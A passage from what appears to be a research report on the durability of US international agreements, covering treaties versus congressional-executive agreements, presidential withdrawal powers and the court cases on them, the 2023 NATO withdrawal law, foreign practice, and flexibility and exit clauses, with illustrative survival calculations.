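|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 4.8 years |
| Treaty's chance rises to 30 percent | 6.0 years | 4.8 years |
| Statute's chance falls to 45 percent | 4.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Statute's life falls to 6 years | 4.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Both last 20 years | 4.0 years | 12.0 years |

Hathaway would presumably choose the last row, since she denies that treaties are more durable. Nyarko's finding that treaties outlast executive agreements supports assigning the treaty a longer life, but it does not show how long a particular agreement would last under the other route. NAFTA would have failed as a treaty, but it lasted 26 years as a statute. A proposal's popularity affects both its chance of passing and how long it lasts, whichever route the president takes.

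Counting expected years also gives every year equal value, and a foreign government might not. If it has to dismantle weapons or build a factory in return, it may need the agreement to last a long time without a break. If the annual risk of exit is constant and consistent with the average lives above, the chance that an agreement passes and then survives 10 years is about 12 percent for the treaty and 17 percent for the statute. For 20 years, the chances are about 7 and 5 percent. They are equal a little before 15 years, so a partner that needs a longer commitment should prefer the treaty route even though the statute yields more expected years.

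The 60 percent is generous for a divided government. Barack Obama could not have joined the Iran nuclear deal by either statute or treaty. In September 2015, the House voted 269 to 162 against approving it. Taylor recounts that when her committee designed the review of the deal, its staff proposed that Congress could block it only if at least 60 senators were opposed, because Republicans could have killed it alone with a simple majority.

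A president can also try a treaty first and then a statute. In 1844 the Senate rejected a treaty to annex Texas by 35 to 16, and the next year Congress annexed Texas by joint resolution, which passed the Senate by 27 to 25. In the illustration, if defeat in the Senate cut the statute's chance of passing from 60 to 30 percent, trying both in that order would give 4 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 8, or about 5.9 expected years, more than either route alone.

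### Constitutional limits

The Constitution describes one procedure for making treaties, and some lawyers believe that important agreements must follow it. Laurence Tribe, the most prominent of them, argued this in 1995, after Congress had approved NAFTA. Opponents of NAFTA made the same argument in court. A trial judge ruled for the government in 1999, and in 2001 an appeals court dismissed the case as a political question that judges should not decide. The objection therefore remains legally unresolved, though Congress and presidents have long ignored it.

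A narrower objection is that Congress can legislate only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it, whereas a treaty can go further. Lower courts had struck down a law protecting migratory birds, but in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld a similar law because it carried out a treaty with Britain. Hathaway accepts the limit and would keep the treaty procedure for whatever lies beyond Congress's powers. She expects that to be very little, because courts now interpret those powers, especially the power over commerce, much more broadly than they did in 1920. Yoo also traces congressional-executive agreements to Congress's legislative powers, but he would require treaties for a wider range of subjects, including arms control and others where the president and Congress have competing powers.

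Custom also matters. The constitutional scholar Louis Henkin thought the two forms generally interchangeable, but warned that using a statute for a major alliance or disarmament agreement might raise doubts. Congress set a precedent in 1972 when it used a joint resolution to approve the first American-Soviet agreement limiting offensive nuclear missiles. Still, even if no court ever upholds the doubts, they can make an agreement less durable, because a later president who wants to leave can cite them as a reason.

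### The NAFTA opinion

Yoo has also argued that a president cannot end one of these agreements alone, because they are statutes and presidents cannot repeal statutes. Leynov (2023) notes that this reasoning would rule out unilateral withdrawal whether Congress approved the agreement before or after the negotiations. If Yoo is right, the form of agreement he would restrict is the harder one to leave. Hathaway makes the weaker claim that a president can end the international obligation, unless Congress has limited that power, but cannot repeal the law.

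The executive branch rejects Yoo's position. In 2018, when Donald Trump was threatening to leave NAFTA, the White House asked the Justice Department whether he needed Congress's permission. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) concludes that he did not. The office reasoned that a congressional-executive agreement consists of two instruments, an international agreement and a statute approving it. NAFTA let any party leave on six months' notice, and Congress had approved that clause without restricting who could use it. A president who gave notice would therefore be carrying out the law.

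The lawyers also relied on precedent. Gerald Ford gave notice of leaving the International Labour Organization in 1975, and Ronald Reagan did the same with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1983. The United States had joined both by statute, and neither president asked Congress first. The lawyers added that Congress could give itself a role when it wanted one, as it did in a 1960 law on postal agreements with Canada and Mexico, which let either the president or Congress cancel the privileges the law granted.

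The opinion has weaknesses as evidence because it is the executive branch's own account of executive power. Klehm (2020) reports in *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA* that the department did not release it until December 2020. By then the new trade agreement had replaced NAFTA, so no court had occasion to test the opinion. The lawyers also declined to say whether Congress could have forbidden withdrawal, so the opinion does not address the strongest version of Hathaway's proposal.

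Bradley (2018) offers independent support in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*. He finds it puzzling that a president who can leave an Article II treaty alone should need permission to leave an agreement that Congress approved by a less demanding procedure. Some scholars answer that only Congress may regulate foreign trade. Bradley replies that presidents cannot make treaties alone either, yet they have ended commercial treaties alone, as Franklin Roosevelt did with Italy in 1936. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues, by contrast, that a president may not exclude Congress from the decision.

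### When the agreement ends and the statute stays

If Bradley is right, Hathaway's claim about durability depends on the law that remains after a president has withdrawn from an agreement. Congress could write that law to last, but it usually hasn't in trade, where it uses these agreements most prominently. When Bradley wrote, the United States had 14 free trade agreements with 20 countries, and for most of them the implementing statute lapses on the day the agreement ends. A general trade law of 1974, which covered NAFTA and a few others, keeps the agreed duties in place for one year after an agreement ends, but the president can restore the old rates sooner by proclamation. NAFTA's own statute granted many of its benefits to any "NAFTA country", and Canada and Mexico met that definition only while the agreement applied to them.

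Golove and Lederman think courts should presume the same result where a statute is silent, because a law passed to carry out an agreement loses its purpose when the agreement ends. Congress could override that presumption, but it could do the same in a law implementing an Article II treaty. The Senate could also consent to a treaty on the condition that the president not withdraw without Congress's approval. On their account, durability depends on the terms legislators write, whether they use a statute or a treaty.

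They also doubt that a surviving statute would reassure foreign governments. A foreign government signs a treaty to gain a legal right to what it has been promised, and after a U.S. withdrawal it would have only a law that Congress could repeal without breaking any promise. This argument is persuasive for trade, where the partner would probably respond by raising its own tariffs, leaving Congress little reason to keep American ones low. It is less persuasive where the partner mainly cares what the United States does. For example, the domestic law behind the ozone treaties would still restrict American chemicals if a president withdrew from the treaties.

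A surviving statute can also make it easier to rejoin an organisation. Congress authorised membership of UNESCO in 1946 and did not repeal the law when the United States left in 1984. Presidents of both parties used it to rejoin without a new vote on membership, in 2003 and, after a second departure, in 2023. But the law has not prevented withdrawals. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced a third, effective at the end of 2026.

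Golove and Lederman ask why any president would choose the procedure that constrains presidents most. Hathaway answers that presidents serve for four or eight years and may want to bind their successors. She also expects the Senate to cooperate, because senators cannot now stop a president from leaving a treaty they approved, while a statute could require the president to return to Congress before withdrawing. When Senator Ted Stevens objected that NAFTA's side agreement on the environment should have been a treaty, no other senator supported him. But presidents have not followed Hathaway's advice. They have turned instead to nonbinding agreements like those that Bradley and colleagues collected, which a successor can drop without repealing anything.

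## The view that control over withdrawal matters more than the ratification vote

A president who can end a treaty alone needs no votes to do it, whatever majority approved the treaty. Some scholars therefore think that the rule for leaving affects durability more than the rule for joining. On this view, a two-thirds vote protects a treaty only through political pressure, which a president can choose to ignore. The Senate approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change unanimously in 1992. In January 2026 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave it, without consulting the Senate, as Nevitt and Patel (2026) recount in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*

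### Repeated turnovers

Suppose that each new president withdraws from the treaty with probability q, independently of what earlier presidents did. The treaty then survives n turnovers with probability (1 − q)^n.

| Chance that each new president leaves | In force after 1 turnover | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 10 percent | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
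| 30 percent | 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |

Presidents usually serve four or eight years, so four turnovers take roughly 16 to 32 years. Even with a 10 percent risk of withdrawal at each turnover, about a third of treaties would end over that time. With a 30 percent risk, about three quarters would.

The ratification vote affects a treaty's chance of survival only if it makes new presidents less likely to want to leave. Defenders of the two-thirds rule think it does, because a new president would have to overrule allies who voted for the treaty. Requiring the legislature's approval for withdrawal can protect the treaty even when the president wants to leave. Suppose that each new president has a 30 percent chance of wanting to leave, and that the legislature agrees a quarter of the time. The risk of withdrawal at each turnover falls from 30 percent to 7.5 percent, and the chance of surviving four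 turnovers rises from 24 to 73 percent. For the ratification vote alone to achieve this, broad support at entry would have to make presidents only a quarter as likely to want to leave. But if the president's party controls the legislature and the legislature agrees nine times in ten, the chance of survival rises only to 28 percent.

Real treaties do not all face the same risk. If half face a 10 percent risk at each change of government and half face a 30 percent risk, about 45 percent survive four changes, and nearly three quarters of the survivors are low-risk treaties. Old treaties would therefore look safer than new ones even if no treaty's risk had changed.

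### What American courts have decided

In the nineteenth century the US Congress often authorised or instructed the president to give notice of withdrawal from a treaty, and presidents regularly complied. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) dates the first withdrawal by a president acting alone to 1899, when William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland. Withdrawal by the president alone became the normal method during the twentieth century.

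Only one dispute about control over treaty withdrawal has reached the U.S. Supreme Court. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled against Carter and an appeals court ruled for him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), without hearing argument, the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision and ordered the case dismissed.

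Six justices voted for dismissal, but no five of them agreed on a reason. Four, led by William Rehnquist, considered the dispute a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to settle. They reasoned that the Constitution has no rule on ending treaties and that different treaties might call for different procedures. Lewis Powell thought courts could decide such a dispute but that this one had come too early, because neither chamber had formally opposed Carter. The Senate had debated a resolution requiring its approval but had never taken a final vote. Thurgood Marshall gave no reasons. Of the other three, William Brennan would have ruled for Carter because presidents alone decide which foreign governments to recognise, while Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted a full hearing.

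*Goldwater* therefore left Carter's decision in place without establishing that presidents may withdraw from treaties unilaterally. Powell added that if Congress had formally challenged the president, the Court would have had a duty to decide. He also pointed out that Rehnquist's reasoning would prevent judges from stopping a president who put a treaty into effect after the Senate had rejected it. The appeals court, whose ruling the justices set aside, had avoided deciding whether a president could withdraw from NATO unilaterally and whether the Senate could reserve a role in termination when it consents to a treaty.

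In the next prominent case, *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), thirty-two members of the House led by Dennis Kucinich challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. The trial judge, John Bates, dismissed the case, and the members did not appeal. Bates ruled that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because the withdrawal had not injured them personally. He also considered the issue a political question as long as Congress had not asserted itself, the Arms Control Association reported. Like Powell, Bates left open what a court should do if Congress had acted.

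Section 313 of the American Law Institute's 2018 Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law covers withdrawal from treaties. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often consult its Restatements but do not have to follow them. According to the draft text in The ALI Adviser's *Authority to Suspend, Terminate, or Withdraw from Treaties*, "established practice" allows the president to withdraw when the treaty or international law permits it. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*, by former climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and law professor Jean Galbraith, explains that this mainstream view applies only where neither the Senate's resolution of ratification nor a statute limits withdrawal.

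### The claim of exclusive power

The Open Skies Treaty allows its parties to fly unarmed surveillance missions over each other's territory and to withdraw on six months' notice. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the secretaries of state and defence to notify four committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration instead notified Congress and the other parties on the same day, 22 May 2020.

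If the administration had waited the 120 days before giving its six months' notice, the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021, two months after Joe Biden became president, and he could have revoked the notice. Instead the United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Krepon, 2020), a blog post that is mostly an analysis by the Georgetown lawyer David Koplow, describes a proposal, which the other parties did not follow, that they treat the notice as invalid and pause their activities until Biden's inauguration.

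The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) defends the administration's decision by claiming that the president has an exclusive power to withdraw from treaties, which Congress may not restrict even by statute. When the same office considered NAFTA in 2018, it declined to say whether Congress could forbid withdrawal. Presidents had long claimed only an independent power, which lets them act when Congress has not prohibited it. The Congressional Research Service found no earlier public claim of exclusivity by the executive branch, although the Office of Legal Counsel had taken that position in internal advice.

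The office started from the president's responsibility for carrying out treaties and conducting diplomacy. It reasoned that leaving a treaty requires a message to foreign governments, that only the president can speak for the country, and that the country must speak with one voice. The office also found no case in which a treaty had stayed in force against the president's wishes.

The argument about diplomacy establishes who sends the notice, but not who decides whether to send it. In 1883 and 1915, presidents delivered notices that Congress had ordered. The office replied that those presidents may have agreed with the policy, and that Woodrow Wilson refused a similar order in 1920. Its historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because it knew of no earlier law that prohibited or delayed a withdrawal, and so of no failed attempt by Congress to keep the country in a treaty this way.

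If the office is right, Congress cannot fix the problem with better terms, such as the condition on withdrawal that Golove and Lederman suggested. When the Senate considered a similar condition for the SALT II treaty in 1979, the office advised that it would be unconstitutional whether the Senate imposed it or Congress enacted it by statute. These opinions do not bind courts or Congress, but executive officials generally follow them. Congress took no formal action after the Open Skies withdrawal, though Koplow thought a lawsuit by either chamber would have forced the Supreme Court to decide.

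A court hearing such a case would probably use three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills. Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither authorised nor prohibited it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the two may share authority. When Congress has prohibited it, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the action is lawful only if the Constitution gives the president exclusive authority. Carter and Bush probably acted in the zone of twilight. Trump's withdrawal from Open Skies belongs in the last category if the 2019 law was valid.

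Presidents rarely win in court when they act against the will of Congress. Their first such win in the Supreme Court appears to have been *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* in 2015, which concerned a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The Court held that only the president may recognise foreign states. The Office of Legal Counsel applies the Court's reasoning about speaking with one voice to treaties, but the justices expressly declined to endorse a general exclusive presidential power over diplomacy. In 2012, in the same dispute, they had also held that courts may decide whether a statute unconstitutionally restricts the president in foreign affairs. A president who broke a law against treaty withdrawal would therefore find it harder than Carter did to have the case dismissed as a political question.

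### The mirror principle

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, denies that presidents have any general power to withdraw from international agreements on their own. He thinks *Goldwater* and *Kucinich* provide no basis for such a power, because the courts in those cases declined to decide the question. He proposes the mirror principle instead, under which leaving an agreement requires the same degree of legislative approval as joining it. Nevitt and Patel explain that withdrawing from an Article II treaty would then require approval by two thirds of the Senate or by Congress.

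Supporters of the principle point out that the Constitution makes both treaties and statutes "the supreme Law of the Land", and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Thomas Jefferson's 1801 statement that only an act of the legislature could rescind a treaty also supports their view. So does a 1791 comment by James Madison, who wondered whether the president and Senate could end a treaty with Britain or whether the House must also agree, without mentioning the president acting alone.

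The effect on durability could be large. In the earlier Senate model, 51 votes were enough to leave a treaty, so one approved by 67 votes to 33 was exposed to exit once 18 supporters turned against it. If leaving took 67 votes, 34 supporters would have to turn. If opponents could use a statute but needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, 27 would have to turn. In the version where 40 percent of new senators support the treaty, expected support falls low enough for exit by statute only when all the original senators have been replaced, and it never falls low enough for exit by a two-thirds vote.

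Critics reply that practice has already settled the matter. Bradley told Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that presidents have made almost all American treaty withdrawals in the last 50 years on their own. The comparison with statutes is also imperfect, because Congress can pass a statute over the president's veto, but the United States can never join a treaty against the president's wishes. Critics prefer a comparison with senior officials, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent but can often dismiss alone. That comparison is imperfect too, because an official works for the president, while a treaty is a promise by the country.

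Another objection is that presidents must be able to respond quickly when another party cheats or circumstances change. This is more persuasive for suspending a treaty than for leaving it, since withdrawal usually takes months of notice. Requiring the same two-thirds Senate vote for withdrawal as for ratification would also let 34 senators keep the country in a treaty that most of Congress wanted to leave, and senators who expected this might be more reluctant to approve treaties.

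Presidents could also avoid the rule by choosing another kind of agreement. Under the mirror principle, a successor could end a sole executive agreement or a political commitment without Congress, because making it did not require Congress either. As presidents have moved away from treaties, the principle has protected a shrinking share of American commitments.

### The 2023 law on leaving NATO

Congress has applied a version of the mirror principle to one treaty. Section 1250A of the defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2023 forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding agreement, without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars spending on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days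 before any withdrawal. It appears to be the first American statute that prohibits a president from unilaterally leaving a treaty.

Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, sponsored the law in the Senate. Rubio became Trump's secretary of state in January 2025, which put a sponsor of the restriction in charge of the department that would normally handle a notice of withdrawal. Supporters of the screening argument hope for this kind of overlap, but it does not guarantee that Rubio would resist an order from the president.

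When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the law in late February 2026, no president had defied it and no court had ruled on it. If a president did, the harder legal question might be who could sue. The Senate's version of the law would have let either chamber authorise a lawsuit in its own name, but negotiators removed that provision. A chamber could still vote to sue, and the vote would probably help it establish standing, but a chamber led by the president's party might not hold that vote. Private plaintiffs would need a specific injury, such as losing rights under the many American laws that refer to NATO.

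Winning in court might not be enough, because the treaty's central promise is mutual defence and judges probably could not make a president send troops. A country could therefore remain a member while its allies stopped relying on it. Congress can preserve part of a commitment by other means. After Carter ended the Taiwan treaty, it passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which commits the United States to making defensive arms available to Taiwan but does not replace the promise of mutual defence.

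An older restriction, on leaving the World Health Organization, has been partly tested. The law that authorised the United States to join allows it to leave only on a year's notice and after meeting its financial obligations for the organisation's current fiscal year. The United States left in January 2026, a year after giving notice, although the organisation said the country still owed dues.

Timing limits how often Congress can repeat the NATO approach, because a president can veto a law restricting withdrawal, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress has the best chance of passing such a law while a president who supports the treaty is in office, but that is also when the law seems least urgent.

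### Exit in other countries

British ministers can generally make and leave treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that the government exercises in the Crown's name. But in the *Miller* case of January 2017, the UK Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that ministers could not give notice of leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament. EU membership was a source of domestic law and individual rights, which ministers cannot remove without Parliament. The ruling does not affect treaties that ministers can leave without changing domestic law.

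Parliament passed the necessary act within two months, by 494 votes to 122 at the bill's final Commons stage, and Britain gave notice on 29 March. The decision delayed the government and forced a public vote in Parliament, but it did not keep Britain in the EU. A simple-majority requirement gives weak protection in a parliamentary system, because a new government that wants to leave usually controls the legislature. This corresponds to the case in the model above where the legislature agrees nine times in ten.

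In South Africa a similar requirement had more effect. The government notified the UN in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled the notice unconstitutional, reasoning that Parliament had approved the treaty, so it also had to approve withdrawal. The government revoked the notice in March, before it took effect. It then introduced a bill to repeal the law implementing the treaty, but later withdrew the bill. The governing party had a parliamentary majority throughout, so the need for a vote can matter even when a government could probably win one.

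President Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the International Criminal Court without asking the Senate, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2019. In 2021 the Philippine Supreme Court dismissed a challenge because the withdrawal was already complete. But the court added that a president may not withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if the Senate consented to it on the condition that the Senate must also approve any withdrawal. The American Office of Legal Counsel considers that kind of condition unconstitutional.

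The Dutch constitution requires parliamentary approval both to join treaties and to leave them, and Denmark's requires parliament's consent to end a treaty that parliament approved. The legal scholars Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg compiled the rules of about 100 countries and found that most let the executive withdraw alone, but that a growing minority require the legislature's approval. Their data do not show whether treaties last longer where the legislature must approve withdrawal.

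### Whether an old consent allows re-entry

How long an exit lasts depends on what the next president must do to rejoin. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention but did not vote on the Paris Agreement, which only parties to the convention can join. If the original Senate vote still counts, a future president could rejoin the convention 90 days after filing the papers and the Paris Agreement 30 days after that. If a new vote is needed, 34 senators could keep the country out of both, unless the president found a way to rejoin without the Senate.

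Biniaz and Galbraith argue that leaving a treaty ends American membership but not the Senate's consent to join, which remains in effect unless the Senate repeals it. Nevitt and Patel add that the 1992 resolution has no expiry date and does not require continuous membership. The age of a consent also seems to be no obstacle, since presidents sometimes ratify treaties years after the Senate approves them. According to Galbraith, any conditions in the resolution would still apply to a new president.

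The opposing argument is that the Senate's consent covers only one act of ratification. Koplow described the need for a new two-thirds vote as the standard analysis, though he found Galbraith's alternative provocative. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to agree when the president makes a treaty, and rejoining after a complete exit looks much like making one again. The treaty's effects may also have changed. CEI, a think tank that has opposed the convention since the early 1990s, argues in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris* that the senators of 1992 knew little about the costs of climate policy. That is a political reason to hold another vote, but it does not show that the first consent has lapsed.

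No court has decided whether a president can rejoin a treaty using the Senate's original consent. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Schonhardt that judges might decline to rule, either because they consider the question political or because nobody has standing to sue. In that case a president who rejoined would probably succeed, as presidents who withdraw do now. Opponents could try to prevent this by having the Senate repeal its old resolution or Congress pass a law against rejoining. The old consent is of little use for a bilateral treaty, because one party's withdrawal ends the treaty.

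In the model, easy re-entry raises the chance that a country is in the treaty after several changes of president. Suppose that each new president leaves with a probability of 30 percent if the country is in the treaty, and rejoins with a probability of 30 percent if it is out. After four turnovers, the chance that the country is a member is 51 percent. If rejoining needs a new two-thirds vote and its probability falls to 2 percent, the chance of membership is 26 percent. Under either rule, the chance that the country has never left is 24 percent, and this is the figure that matters to a partner that needs an unbroken commitment.

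## The view that staged and conditional consent makes treaties last

A new government that dislikes one part of a treaty may have no lawful choice but to keep the whole treaty or leave it. Some scholars think treaties last longer when governments have other options, such as suspending an obligation temporarily, renegotiating on a date fixed in advance, or replacing an expired agreement with a revised one. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, argues that uncertainty is a major reason states break their promises, and that they are less likely to break agreements designed to allow for it. The chance that a treaty's opponents will win the next election is one such uncertainty.

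The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares exit clauses to insurance policies. States that can leave a treaty if it turns out badly will accept deeper obligations, and more states will join. But if leaving is too easy, governments will leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will put less effort into carrying it out. If leaving is too hard, some states will never join and others will break the treaty instead. Drafters have to choose terms between these extremes without knowing who will be in power when a state considers leaving.

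### Consent with conditions

The Senate can attach several kinds of statement to a resolution of ratification. A reservation excludes or changes the legal effect of certain provisions for the state that makes it. An understanding records how the state interprets a provision, and a declaration usually announces a policy without changing any obligation. Other conditions apply only to the president, who may have to certify specific facts before ratifying or report to Congress annually afterwards.

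A reservation can exempt a state from the provision that a later government would most want to escape. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) describes several Caribbean states that had no such reservation when international bodies restricted their use of the death penalty in the 1990s. In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago left a protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, and rejoined the same day with a reservation excluding complaints from prisoners sentenced to death. The committee found the reservation invalid, and in 2000 the country left again. Reservations are mainly a feature of human rights law. In the sample used in Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016), 32 percent of human rights agreements had at least one reservation when they entered into force, compared with 1 percent of economic agreements.

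A condition that the president must meet before ratifying has no further effect once the treaty is in force, but an annual certification requirement passes to each new president, who can decline to certify. The Senate adopts conditions by simple majority, though final approval takes two thirds. Fifty-one senators can therefore defeat a treaty without voting against it, by attaching a condition that the president cannot meet.

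### Consent in stages

A treaty's entry-into-force trigger helps determine how long a new government can still abandon it by sending a letter. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, whereas the nuclear test ban has still not taken effect because it requires ratification by particular states. Requiring particular states to ratify protects each of them from being bound while a rival stays out, but it also lets every future government of those states block the treaty until its state has ratified.

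Negotiators can also begin with a framework convention, which sets up institutions and general duties, and add binding limits later in protocols that states approve separately. A government that rejects a protocol can stay in the convention, and its successor can join the protocol without starting again. The ozone treaties of 1985 and 1987 followed this pattern. But leaving the convention can also end a state's commitments under later agreements. A state that leaves the 1992 climate convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement.

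Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states may apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. A state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, so a new government can end the arrangement quickly. Yet the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules before 1995, operated provisionally for 47 years with an exit period of only 60 days' notice. A member that left would have lost its agreed access to the others' markets, which probably protected the arrangement more than a stricter exit clause could have.

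A fixed-term treaty expires on a set date unless the parties renew or replace it. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which assigned export quotas to coffee producers. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers expected to grow. Because the term was limited, both sides could accept the first quotas, which later agreements changed in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. If the first shares had been permanent, African governments would have had good reason to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a fixed term, of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

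At some periodic reviews, such as the conferences NPT members hold every five years, the parties only discuss how the treaty is working, while at others they decide whether it will continue. Between reviews, an escape clause lets a government suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. GATT's escape clause allowed members to temporarily protect industries suffering serious injury from imports, and they used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. A new government elected on a promise to protect such an industry could therefore keep the promise and stay in the agreement.

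### The earliest exit date

A lock-in period followed by a notice period sets a minimum length for a state's membership. If a treaty has a three-year lock-in and then requires one year's notice, no original member can lawfully leave under the withdrawal clause until four years after the treaty enters into force.

Whether a government with a four-year term can complete an exit depends on when it takes office.

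| Government takes office | Earliest notice | Exit takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months before entry into force | After its term | After its term | It cannot give notice |
| 6 months before | 3½ years into its term | 4½ years after taking office | Its successor can revoke the notice |
| 6 months after | 2½ years into its term | 3½ years into its term | State is out for the last 6 months |
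| 2 years after | 1 year into its term | 2 years into its term | State is out for the last 2 years |
| 3 years or more after | First day | 1 year into its term | State is out for the last 3 years |

If the government takes office on the day the treaty enters into force, exit takes effect exactly as its term ends. Any government that takes office later can complete an exit if it gives notice promptly. The Paris Agreement has these periods and entered into force shortly before Donald Trump first took office, so he could complete his first withdrawal only near the end of his term.

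A longer lock-in protects the treaty from the first hostile government but not from one that takes office after the lock-in ends. The notice period would have to be at least four years to prevent that later government from completing an exit within its term. The most common notice periods are six and twelve months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, places a four-month period at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed. Koremenos and Nau also found that lock-in periods are longer in treaties that address a commitment problem, in which a government may later be tempted to abandon a promise it now wants to keep. Notice periods are longer where states have a continuing incentive to cheat.

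Some treaties impose obligations that continue after a country leaves. Many bilateral investment treaties have a sunset clause, which protects existing investments for another 10, 15 or 20 years after termination. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investment, has a 20-year clause, so Italy, which left in 2016, must protect earlier investments until 2036.

Long sunset clauses may not discourage exit, however. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, examined 473 investment treaties covering 112 countries and 50 years, and argues that a long sunset period can benefit a host country whose reputation has improved. In these data, countries that import capital were more likely to terminate a treaty on their own if its sunset clause was longer, possibly because existing investors keep their protection and so find the exit less alarming.

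### Evidence from large samples

Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have a limited term, including more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. In the chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, she reports that 70 percent contain a withdrawal clause and 19 percent an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no limited term, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

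Nyarko found that treaties outlast executive agreements. He counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the State Department's annual list, and Koremenos objects that he did not control for how long the parties had meant it to last. For example, the United States and Taiwan made four short-term agreements on American farm exports between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities as markets changed. Nyarko's method counts such a series as several failures, although cooperation continued throughout. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's sample that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a limited term.

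Her sample gives weaker support to the claim that flexibility makes cooperation last. It shows that states tend to choose limited terms when they are uncertain how the benefits of an agreement will change. To conclude that limited terms prevent failure, one must also assume that states choose well, or compare similar agreements with and without such terms. States may also have other reasons for choosing limited terms. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the choice depends significantly on the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate.

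Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period, 191 (3.5 percent) had lost at least one member by withdrawal. Some withdrawals occurred because a state joined an updated treaty. Ratifying a revised labour convention, for example, can automatically end a state's membership of the old one. But Helfer excluded treaties without an express exit clause from his database of withdrawals, so his figures cannot show whether such a clause makes members more likely to stay.

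Prohibiting exit does not always prevent it, though. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. They returned within a few years, and the organisations treated their departures as temporary absences. Helfer concludes that a ban on exit may not be the best way to promote cooperation.

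Escape clauses seem to work best where governments already face strong courts and voters. A study of human rights treaties from 1976 to 2007, described by Helfer, found that stable democracies were the most likely to suspend rights formally in an emergency. They usually explained which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments with weaker courts and less accountable leaders tended to give little information and keep their suspensions in place for years. An escape clause may therefore give a democratic government an alternative to leaving the treaty, but it does little to restrain a new government that has taken control of the courts.

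### The chemical weapons conditions

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. Members must destroy their stocks and accept inspections, including challenge inspections, which another member can demand at short notice anywhere on their territory. Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in 1993. In the 1995–96 Congress, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended approval with seven conditions, but the administration had the vote postponed when it expected to lose. The Senate approved the convention with 28 conditions on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26.

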